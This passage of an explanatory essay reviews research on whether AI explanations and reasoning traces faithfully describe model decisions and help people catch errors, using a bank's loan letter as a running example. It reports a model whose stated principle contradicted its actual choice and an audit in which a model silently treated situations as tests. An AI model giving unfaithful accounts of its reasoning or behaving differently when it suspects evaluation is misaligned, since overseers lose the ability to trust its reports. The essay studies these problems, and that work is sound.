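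The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the predictor is right in 70% of cases without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 9 / 30, or 30%. A gain of 100% means perfect prediction, 0% means the explanation didn't help, and a negative gain means it made predictions worse.

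Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. They averaged the results of five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains between 11% and 37%. In absolute terms, their accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they used reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users.

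A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. The model's account therefore seems to contain information that an outside observer can't work out from the answer. A company that asks a second model to explain the first one's answers would lose this information.

Explanations from very small models were the least helpful, but among the leading commercial models, size made no clear difference. More reasoning before the answer did little to improve the explanations further.

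Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, even though its explanation implied that it would continue.

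Attempts to hide social bias don't seem to explain most of these failures. In an income-prediction task, explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to be highly misleading if the new case had a different level of education, and about 1.25 times as likely if it had a different occupation. A change of sex, race or age made no difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the factors that matter most to the task. That is plausible, though an average over thousands of cases could miss a few in which a model does conceal a bias. The car example also shows that sex can matter.

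The result is less reassuring for lay readers than for auditors. The predictors were language models, which read every word of an explanation, and the questions were yes-or-no decisions about short profiles. Even the best explanations left about two-thirds of the wrong predictions uncorrected. An explanation can also help people predict a model's decisions without describing how it works, as the highlighted punctuation marks do in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary classifier.

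These results are compatible with the hint experiments, because a model's account can describe how it usually treats ordinary factors and still omit an unusual influence. The loan officer's trace may be a fair guide to how the model weighs debts but omit the officer's remark. The officer can test for this by deleting the remark and asking again several times. If the advice usually changes, and the original trace didn't mention the remark, the trace omitted something that affected the advice.

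### Six measures that only partly agree

Researchers have devised many automatic tests of traces, most of which alter something and watch the answer, like the deletion tests for attributions. Sun and colleagues compared six:

| Measure | What the tester does | Expected result if the trace is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts the trace short and asks for the answer | The original answer becomes less likely |
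| Adding a mistake | Puts an error into one step and lets the model continue | The original answer becomes less likely |
| Filler | Replaces the trace with meaningless symbols | The original answer becomes less likely |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the first part and lets the model continue | The answer stays the same |
| Comparing attributions | Calculates which words of the question contributed to the trace and which to the answer | The two sets of attributions are similar |
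| Unlearning | Trains the model to forget the knowledge behind one step | The answer changes |

If all six measures captured the same quality, a model that improved on one should also improve on the others. To test this, Sun and colleagues had a model write several traces for each question, scored them on one measure, and trained the model to write traces more like the highest-scoring ones. They then scored the new traces on the other measures. They did this with three small open models and two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on science and one on logic. They didn't train on the attribution measure, because it takes too much computation.

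Training on one measure often did not improve the others. Among the four measures that cut, edit or replace the trace, training on one improved another in 96 of 144 combinations, or two-thirds, compared with the half or so expected by chance if the measures were unrelated. Training on the unlearning measure improved the others more reliably, in 47 of 55 combinations.

On the science questions, training on the filler measure raised the unlearning score 83% as much as training on unlearning itself did, while training on the adding-mistakes measure raised it only about a fifth as much. Even the larger of these two gains was small, at 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about four more steps in every hundred that changed the answer when the model forgot them.

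Sun and colleagues therefore recommend using several measures, and consider unlearning the best single training target. Their models had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models probably have, so the exact pattern may differ in those larger models. Still, as with tests of attributions, one score isn't enough, because a trace that fails when someone inserts a mistake may pass when someone rewords it.

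Five of the six measures also can't find an influence that the trace leaves out, because they test whether the answer depends on what the trace contains. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this limit for unlearning, which covers only knowledge that the trace states. The loan officer's trace could do well on all five if the model used every step about debts and missed payments, even though the officer's remark had also pushed the model towards refusal. A provider that calls its traces "faithful" should say whether it tested for unused steps, missing influences or both.

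### Translating internal activity into text

Because influences can be missing from the trace, researchers also look for them in the model's internal activity. For each word it processes, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. They contain much information, but nobody can read them directly.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate a language model's activations into text using two copies of the model. The first copy turns a list of activations into a short text. The second receives only the text and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the text has to carry information about the activations.

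When the Anthropic team audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the translations indicated that the model sometimes represented a situation as a test without writing this anywhere, so a trace would have missed it. The team confirmed its findings with independent methods. In another experiment, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had trained to misbehave, and agents with the translations did better than those without.

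Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training doesn't directly reward text for being faithful or even understandable. The second copy only has to recover the numbers, and a text with a false sentence in it could still help it do that. The translations became more informative during training on all three models the team tested, but that doesn't guarantee that any particular sentence is true.

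A second technique picks out individual concepts instead of writing sentences. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, which more reliably finds the intermediate results in a model's reasoning. For instance, if a model must identify a country before naming its capital, the lens might show the country even if the model never writes it. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary. They have put a demo online for an open model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released translators for several others, so outsiders can already examine this layer for some models.

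Lindsey said in December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team had found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but was making progress on translating internal activity into text. Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems based on such tools, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

For now, a text translation of internal activity belongs in a layer for auditors, who can test it against other evidence. If a provider showed it to the public as "what the AI was really thinking", readers would be even less likely to spot a mistake in it than in a trace.

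### Whether reasoning helps people spot wrong answers

Even a faithful account of a model's reasoning may not help people decide whether to accept its answer, so Sun treats usefulness as separate from faithfulness and plausibility. Palod and colleagues measured one kind of usefulness, verification, by asking people to judge answers they mostly couldn't check themselves.

They recruited high-school graduates online and divided them into five groups of about 25. Each person saw eight problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, along with DeepSeek R1's answers, four of which were right and four wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random from a larger set. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged right or wrong.

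The groups differed in what they saw with the answer:

- **Answer only:** nothing else.
- **Reasoning trace:** the full text that R1 wrote before answering.
- **Reasoning summary:** a version of the trace in under 250 words, written by GPT-4o mini.
- **One-sided explanation:** up to 250 words by another model, DeepSeek V3, which the researchers had told to explain why the answer was correct, whether or not it was.
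- **Arguments for and against:** up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might be incorrect.

A useful format should lead people to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. The fourth column of the table is the second minus the third, so people who guessed would score 0 and perfect judges would score 100. The last column gives false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

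| Format | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |

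Without any explanation, people did little better than guessing. The trace and the two-sided arguments improved their judgment by almost the same amount. Compared with people who saw no explanation, those who saw the trace accepted many more right answers and about as many wrong ones, while those who saw the two-sided arguments accepted somewhat more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

The summary led people to accept more right answers than the bare answer did (66.0% against 60.4%) and fewer wrong ones (51.0% against 54.2%), although Palod and colleagues describe the two-sided format as the only one that improved both. The trace also improved both, but its advantage on wrong answers was only 0.2 points.

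The paper also states that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the bare answer, but in its table, false trust is highest for the bare answer. The paper acknowledges this in a footnote and suggests that people with limited knowledge had no basis for judging an answer shown alone. The figures support a narrower concern about the one-sided explanation, the only format that made people accept more wrong answers.

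None of these differences is certain. Each group made roughly 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, so the margin of error on each figure in the fourth column is about 13 or 14 points. The trace's advantage over the bare answer is 14.8 points, with a margin of about 19. The true margins are probably wider, because each person made eight judgments and half the problems were the same for everyone. The study is too small to rank the formats, especially the trace against the two-sided arguments.

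The best format also depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the experiment, it was wrong half the time. If it were right 95% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, people with the trace would judge about 74% of answers correctly. People with two-sided arguments would judge about 67% correctly, because they would reject more of the right answers. Two-sided arguments would make more sense where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

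### The explanation people found most helpful

After each problem, participants who had seen more than the answer said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached it. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations, 72% of the two-sided arguments, 64% of the summaries and 57% of the traces.

This order is nearly the reverse of what a designer would want. R1 wrote the trace while working toward its answer. DeepSeek V3 wrote the one-sided explanation afterwards from only the problem and the answer, so it could match R1's method only by coincidence. Yet people were most likely to feel that they understood R1's method after reading the one-sided explanation.

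A trace that people found helpful could also mislead them. They accepted 87% of the answers that came with such a trace and judged 56% correctly. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. This may be partly because a confusing trace is a mild sign that the answer is wrong. The published percentages imply that about 56% of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with 45% of those with helpful ones. Two-sided arguments showed the opposite pattern. People judged 64% of answers correctly when they found the arguments helpful and 51% when they didn't.

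### Results by familiarity with the problem

Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. The table shows how often they then judged the AI's answer correctly, with false trust in brackets.

| Format | Knew the solution | Might solve it | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% (29.2%) | 47.4% (51.0%) | 46.7% (54.3%) |
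| One-sided explanation | 76.9% (33.3%) | 61.0% (37.3%) | 51.2% (53.6%) |
| Reasoning summary | 79.2% (21.4%) | 51.8% (44.9%) | 57.0% (48.1%) |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% (33.3%) | 61.7% (41.3%) | 58.9% (43.9%) |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% (28.6%) | 64.0% (35.7%) | 56.7% (45.9%) |

People who knew the solution did best with the answer alone or a summary, presumably because they could compare the answer with their own. A long trace or a list of objections may have distracted them. People who thought they might solve the problem did best with both sides, and the summary helped them least of the four texts. Palod and colleagues suggest that a short, confident account is most persuasive to people who can follow it but don't know enough to check it.

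Among people who couldn't solve the problem, those who saw the trace had the highest accuracy and the lowest false trust, slightly ahead of those who saw the two-sided arguments. Palod and colleagues still recommend the two-sided format for these readers, though they mainly compare it with the summary.

These results are even less certain than the overall ones because each cell contains only part of a group's judgments. For instance, the 61.5% and 76.9% in the first column would fit 8 and 10 correct judgments out of 13. The results justify testing summaries separately on experts and novices, but not yet giving each group a different format.

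### What to put above the trace

Each participant saw only one format, so the experiment compared possible layers but did not test a layered explanation, in which a reader sees a summary and can then open the trace beneath it. People given the trace were slightly better at judging answers overall, which suggests that a summary can't simply replace it. But few people will read several pages to check one answer without being paid.

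For the loan officer, a designer could put the strongest argument against the advice in the short layer, such as "The applicant's income is well above average, which this advice may underrate." If the designer hid it behind a button, most readers would see only a one-sided explanation, and people accepted the most wrong answers when they saw explanations of that kind.

The objection has to be real. In the integral example, R1's answer was right, and the case against it only listed slips that someone could have made, such as getting a sign wrong. A reader who knows calculus can see that this isn't evidence of an error, but a novice may not. Readers may also learn to ignore objections if every answer comes with one.

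Arguments about whether an answer is right don't describe how the model reached it. An honest heading for them would therefore be "Arguments for and against this advice" rather than "How the AI decided", even if readers said the text had helped them understand how the AI decided.

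## Testing whether readers understand the model and catch its errors

In the false-trust experiment, people were most likely to feel that they understood how DeepSeek R1 had reached its answer after reading an explanation that R1 hadn't written. A bank that asks applicants whether a refusal letter was clear could be misled in the same way. It should first decide which of three outcomes it wants to measure:

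| Outcome | Question for the reader | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | "Was this explanation clear and helpful?" | Readers like the letter |
| Understanding | "Would the model refuse this other applicant?" | Readers can predict the model |
| Verification | "Is anything wrong with this decision? If so, what?" | Readers can catch errors |

Readers' ratings of their trust in the model and of their own understanding should be grouped with satisfaction ratings, because all three are opinions. A reader can rate their understanding five out of five and then predict none of the model's decisions correctly.

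A prediction test needs new cases, and readers must answer before they see the model's output. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns of hindsight bias, in which people who have read an explanation wrongly believe they could have predicted the output.

When the bank tests whether readers catch errors, it also has to separate errors in the decision from errors in the letter, because readers who catch one kind may miss the other. A mix-up in the credit file can lead to a wrong decision that the letter explains faithfully. The letter can also misexplain a correct decision, for example by reversing the effect of income.

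### Understanding the model but missing its mistakes

An explanation can help people understand a model but make them worse at catching its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Some participants could see how the model calculated its prices, and others saw only the result. When the model had few inputs, participants who could see how it worked were better at predicting its output. But participants who could see how a model worked were less likely to correct it when it made a large mistake about an unusual apartment.

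The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted people from the apartment itself. When they added a note saying that an apartment was unusual, the difference essentially disappeared. A short layer could include such a note if the bank can detect unusual applications automatically.

Readers' satisfaction with an explanation also doesn't always match how well they understand it. In the Incremental XAI study, people rated formats about equally helpful even though they predicted house prices much better with some than with others. Anik and Bunt found that detailed explanations made people feel they understood more, although some had overlooked parts of the text.

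### Captions that raise trust

Researchers still often measure only satisfaction. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested plain-language captions for the charts that explainers produce, which is close to putting a short layer beside a deeper one. The study showed 128 people charts about seven models, with and without captions written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 with the captions, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

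Average ratings rose for all seven charts. The results were similar among the 75 people who passed every attention check, and in an earlier test on 63 people that used captions by an older model. So the captions seem to make people feel that they understand more.

Nobody in these tests had to predict an output or find an error. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a logical-sounding caption could have created an illusion of understanding, and they recommend comprehension checks and error-detection tasks where the stakes are high.

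The instructions for the captions may also have raised trust directly, because they required GPT-5.6 Sol to present each chart as a support for human decisions and to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy. One caption reported that charts of this kind had helped factory inspectors find 93% of defects instead of 82%. That result gives readers a reason to trust the system even if they have learned nothing about how it works. The researchers could test for this by adding captions that misread the chart. If trust rose just as much, readers would be responding to the presence of a confident caption rather than to its information about the model.

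### Planted mistakes in worked arithmetic

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, measured verification directly. They gave 125 undergraduates worked solutions to school arithmetic problems and asked whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. Each student checked ten solutions in one of four formats:

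| Format | Judged correctly | Found the faulty step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text shown one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Simplified code that the reader plays through | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph linking the quantities | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The three interactive formats beat plain text on both measures of accuracy. They did not differ significantly in how many solutions students judged correctly, so the experiment doesn't establish that graphs are best. The differences in time between individual formats were not significant either. The paper reports the same test result for time, judging solutions and finding the faulty step. This is probably a copying error, so the exact significance levels are doubtful.

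Nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected all ten would have judged 90% correctly, better than any group did. The interactive formats may therefore have helped partly by making students more suspicious, and one correct solution per student is too few to measure false alarms well. The share of students who found the faulty step is stronger evidence, because they couldn't find it by rejecting everything. The interactive formats' advantage over plain text was also larger on this measure, at 13 to 19 percentage points.

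It isn't clear how much of the gain came from showing the solution in steps. The interactive formats also put the problem beside the solution, summarised its figures and gave each quantity its own colour. To isolate the effect of the steps, the researchers would need a group that saw the same colours and layout but with the whole solution visible from the start.

Students' ratings again differed from their performance. They found more errors with stepwise text than with plain text, but rated both fairly low for helping them find errors.

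The answers in this task were also unusually easy to check, because everything a student needed was on the screen and anyone who can multiply can spot a wrong product by reading. A loan officer can't check an estimated default risk of 34% this way, however clearly the bank explains the attributions.

### Whether explanations help only by making checking easier

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this difference between tasks explains why AI explanations often fail to improve decisions. It claims that an explanation helps someone decide whether to follow an AI's advice only to the extent that it makes the advice easier to check.

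In the main example, an AI highlights a path as a way through a maze. Finding a path can take a long time, but following a highlighted one is quick, so people can accept good advice and solve the maze themselves when the path is blocked. Following the path can confirm that the maze has a way through but can't rule it out, since another path may be open.

If people can recognise correct advice perfectly and otherwise solve the problem alone, their accuracy with the AI is:

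accuracy together = a + (1 − a) × h

Here a is the AI's accuracy and h is the person's own. Fok and Weld take a person who is right 80% of the time and an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Together they reach 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%, so even a very poor adviser helps a little if its advice is easy to check. If the person can't check the advice, always following it would lower their accuracy from 80% to 10%.

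Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, which seldom helps readers check whether the answer is right. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects. The highlight is plausible, but the reviewer later calls the film terrible, and people can discover this only by reading the rest of the review. Similarly, a loan officer who learns that missed payments added 9 points still doesn't know whether the applicant will default.

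Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. They looked for cases in which people and the AI together did better than either did alone:

| Did the explanation make the answer checkable? | Results | Better together than either alone |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 |
| No | 24 | 3 |

In the three exceptions, people also beat both when they saw only the AI's advice and its confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing.

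The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations let people check the answer, and they did so after the results were public. The table would be more convincing if independent judges who didn't know the results had classified the explanations. The test is also strict, because an explanation could help loan officers make far fewer mistakes and still fail if the model alone made even fewer.

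*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) objects that an explanation can improve decisions by helping people decide when to use their own knowledge, even if it doesn't let them check the model's answer. Suppose the bank tells its loan officers that the model is often wrong about self-employed applicants. The warning doesn't show whether the 34% estimate is right, but an officer who has seen the applicant's new contracts may reasonably give those contracts more weight.

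Fok and Weld agree that an explanation can reveal an obvious fault, such as a model basing a lung cancer diagnosis on a mark outside the lung. But they think such clear cases are rare, and point out that an AI can be right for a bad reason, so someone who rejects its answer may be rejecting a correct one.

Fok and Weld also argue that for a single decision, it matters more whether an explanation can be checked than whether it is faithful. This is reasonable for the maze, where nobody needs to know how the AI found the path, but a refused applicant wants to know what the bank's model did. Fok and Weld limit their claim to people deciding whether to take advice, and they consider explanations better suited to audits and to finding faults in models.

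The bank can use their argument to choose what goes in the deeper layers. The attributions help readers understand the model. To help readers verify the decision, the bank should also list facts they can check against their own records, such as the date of each missed payment and the lender that reported it.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

An experiment on AI answers to factual questions fits Fok and Weld's argument well. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight hard yes-or-no style questions each, with answers from an AI that was right half the time. Some answers came with a paragraph of supporting facts, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often people gave the right answer and how well they thought the AI had justified its answers.

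| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Justification when right (1–7) | Justification when wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

Explanations made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. People rated the explanations for right and wrong answers almost identically, so the ratings didn't help identify the wrong answers. Sources helped in both cases, and when the AI was wrong, sources without an explanation helped most.

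The best design would change with a more accurate AI. If the AI were right 95% of the time and people behaved as they did in the experiment, they would be correct in about 77% of cases with both an explanation and sources, and 71% with sources alone. The sources in the experiment were real and mostly accurate. Broken or irrelevant links might not help, and could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

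Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. The researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, and only three questions had them, so the exact difference is uncertain. But people still usually accepted answers that the text beneath contradicted, so a bank shouldn't assume that applicants will notice when its sentence conflicts with its table.

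The sources helped people verify the AI's answers, but links about Brazil's population don't show how a language model produced its answer. The explanations didn't show this either, because they only gave supporting facts. Yet in earlier interviews by Kim and colleagues, nine of 16 people took ChatGPT's responses as at least a somewhat faithful account of how it worked.

### Evidence within the page

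In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to review an AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. People could accept each verdict or ask for more research, and they could open the two documents it was based on without leaving the page. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of how certain the AI was, and a third saw only the verdict and a percentage for certainty.

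| Written explanation | Opened all the documents | Accepted right verdicts | Accepted wrong verdicts | Helpfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 72.8% | 35.5% | 3.32 |
| Of the verdict | 57% | 76.1% | 39.5% | 3.88 |
| Of the certainty | 55% | 71.4% | 32.1% | 3.80 |

People found both written explanations more helpful than the percentage alone, but the explanations did not significantly change which verdicts they accepted.

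Explanations also reduced how often people opened the documents, presumably because some felt the explanation had told them enough. This is awkward for layered design, because a better short layer may lead fewer readers to check it against the detail.

All the opening rates were higher than in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where people clicked on a source about 26% of the time. Warren and colleagues suggest that people are more willing to open a box on the same page than follow a link to another website. Their participants were also being paid to fact-check, and in a trial run some focused so much on the documents that they ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added a five-minute limit to draw attention back to the AI.

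Participants named the documents as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else. But everyone could open them, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse people would have done without them.

### A test for the loan letter

None of these experiments uses a model like the bank's to compare a short layer alone with the same layer plus optional detail. Before sending any letters, the bank could run that experiment with volunteers acting as applicants.

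Each volunteer would judge eight letters, each with a page of facts the applicant would know, such as income, addresses and payment history. Four letters would be correct. Two would rest on an error in the credit file, and two would misstate the table, for example by giving income as a reason for refusal. Each letter should be faulty for some volunteers and correct for others, so that an odd case doesn't make one kind of error seem easier to catch.

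The bank would divide the volunteers into three groups at random:

- **Short layer only:** the sentence, with nothing to open.
- **Optional detail:** the same sentence, with a button that opens the table and the data behind it.
- **Everything open:** the sentence, table and data together on one page.

The experiment would then run in this order:

1. Volunteers judge whether each letter contains a mistake, and point to it. As in the arithmetic experiment, this separates people who found the error from people who were merely suspicious.
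2. They read a few more letters in the same format, all of them correct, and predict the model's decision on new applicants. These letters have to be correct because a letter that reversed the effect of income would teach readers something false about the model.
3. They rate the letters for clarity and helpfulness. Ratings come last so that they don't influence the other answers.

The planted errors should appear both in refusals that seem deserved and in ones that seem unfair. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people who agreed with a model's verdict noticed fewer flaws in its reasoning and still reported high trust. If every faulty letter described a sympathetic applicant, the volunteers would look much better at catching errors than they are.

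The bank should report results for correct and faulty letters separately. Half the letters in the test are faulty, far more than in real use, and with separate figures anyone can recalculate the result for a more realistic error rate.

Layering works as intended if volunteers who see everything do better than those who see only the sentence, and those who get the button keep most of that gain. If the open page helps but the button doesn't, too few people are pressing it, and the bank should print the detail. If the open page makes people worse at catching errors, as the clear model did with apartments, the bank should shorten it or start by pointing out what is unusual.

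### How many people the test needs

Because many people won't press the button, the test needs far more volunteers than it seems to. Suppose that reading the detail increases the share of letters a person judges correctly by 15 percentage points, but only 20% of people open it. If the button does nothing for the others, the average gain in that group is:

0.20 × 15 + 0.80 × 0 = 3 points

A common rule of thumb gives the number of judgments each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level:

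judgments per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share of letters that people judge correctly, and d is the difference to detect, written as a fraction. With p at 0.5, detecting a difference of 15 points takes 4 / 0.15², or about 180 judgments per group. Detecting the average gain of 3 points takes 4 / 0.03², or about 4,400. That is 25 times as many, because the difference is a fifth as large and the formula divides by its square.

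| Share who open the detail | Average gain | Judgments per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 points | 180 |
| 50% | 7.5 points | 710 |
| 20% | 3 points | 4,400 |
| 10% | 1.5 points | 18,000 |

These figures assume that every judgment is independent, but one person's eight judgments aren't, because a careful person tends to do well on all of them. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the number of judgments needed by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of judgments per person and r measures how alike one person's judgments are. With eight letters per person and an r of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.7. The bank would then need about 940 people per group to detect a difference of 3 points, but only about 38 to detect a difference of 15.

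The formula also helps with interpreting published results. Each group in Warren and colleagues' experiment judged about 280 wrong verdicts. Even if those judgments were independent, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. They found no significant difference, but the explanation could still have helped or harmed by several points.

The bank can save money by first comparing readers who get only the short layer with readers who get every layer already open, since almost everyone in the second group will see the detail. If this comparison shows no benefit, a large study of the button is hard to justify. If the detail does help, the bank still has to test the button, because people who choose to open the detail may gain more or less from it than people who are shown it automatically.

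A bank that sends thousands of refusals a month could also add the button to a random half of its real letters. It couldn't plant errors in those letters, so it would have to count how many applicants in each half reported a genuine error. Such reports may be so rare that even thousands of letters aren't enough to show a difference between the halves.

### Comparing people who open the detail with people who don't

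We can't avoid these numbers by comparing volunteers in the optional group who pressed the button with those who didn't, because the two sets of people differed before anyone pressed anything. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 volunteers are careful and catch 70% of faulty letters, while the other 700 are hurried and catch 40%. Suppose also that opening the detail has no effect on how many they catch.

| | Opened the detail | Didn't open it |
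|---|---|---|
| Careful volunteers | 150 | 150 |
| Hurried volunteers | 50 | 650 |
| Faulty letters caught | 62.5% | 45.6% |

The people who opened the detail catch errors at a rate 17 points higher than those who didn't, although the detail helped none of them. The bias can also go the other way. If people mostly open the detail when a letter confuses them, those who open it may do worse than the rest even if it helps them.

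Readers who choose to check sources may differ from those who don't, which makes it hard to tell how much checking helps. Kim and colleagues found that people answered 60.1% of questions correctly when they clicked on a source and 49.2% when they didn't. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked, while 45 clicked every time they could, so the comparison is largely between different people. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted the AI less relied on the documents more. Someone who distrusts an AI is likely to reject more of its wrong answers whether or not they read the documents.

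The fair comparison is between everyone who was offered the detail and everyone who wasn't, because chance alone decided who was in which group. The bank can then estimate the benefit to those who opened the detail by dividing the average gain by the share who opened it, which here is 3 points divided by 0.20, or 15 points. This doesn't make a small study adequate, because dividing by 0.20 also makes the margin of error five times as wide.

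The division also assumes that an unopened button has no effect, which may be false. When the AI in Kim and colleagues' experiment was wrong, people were right 27.5% of the time with sources on the screen and 19.5% without them, a gain of 8 points. People shown sources clicked on them in 25% of these cases. If the sources helped only through clicking, clicking would have to raise accuracy by 32 points in the cases where people clicked. But people were right in only 37% of those cases, so under that assumption they would have been right in 5% without the sources. That is hard to believe, although the 8-point gain has a margin of error of about 5 points. The links may have made some people think harder without opening them. On a refusal letter, a button could just as easily reassure people who never press it.
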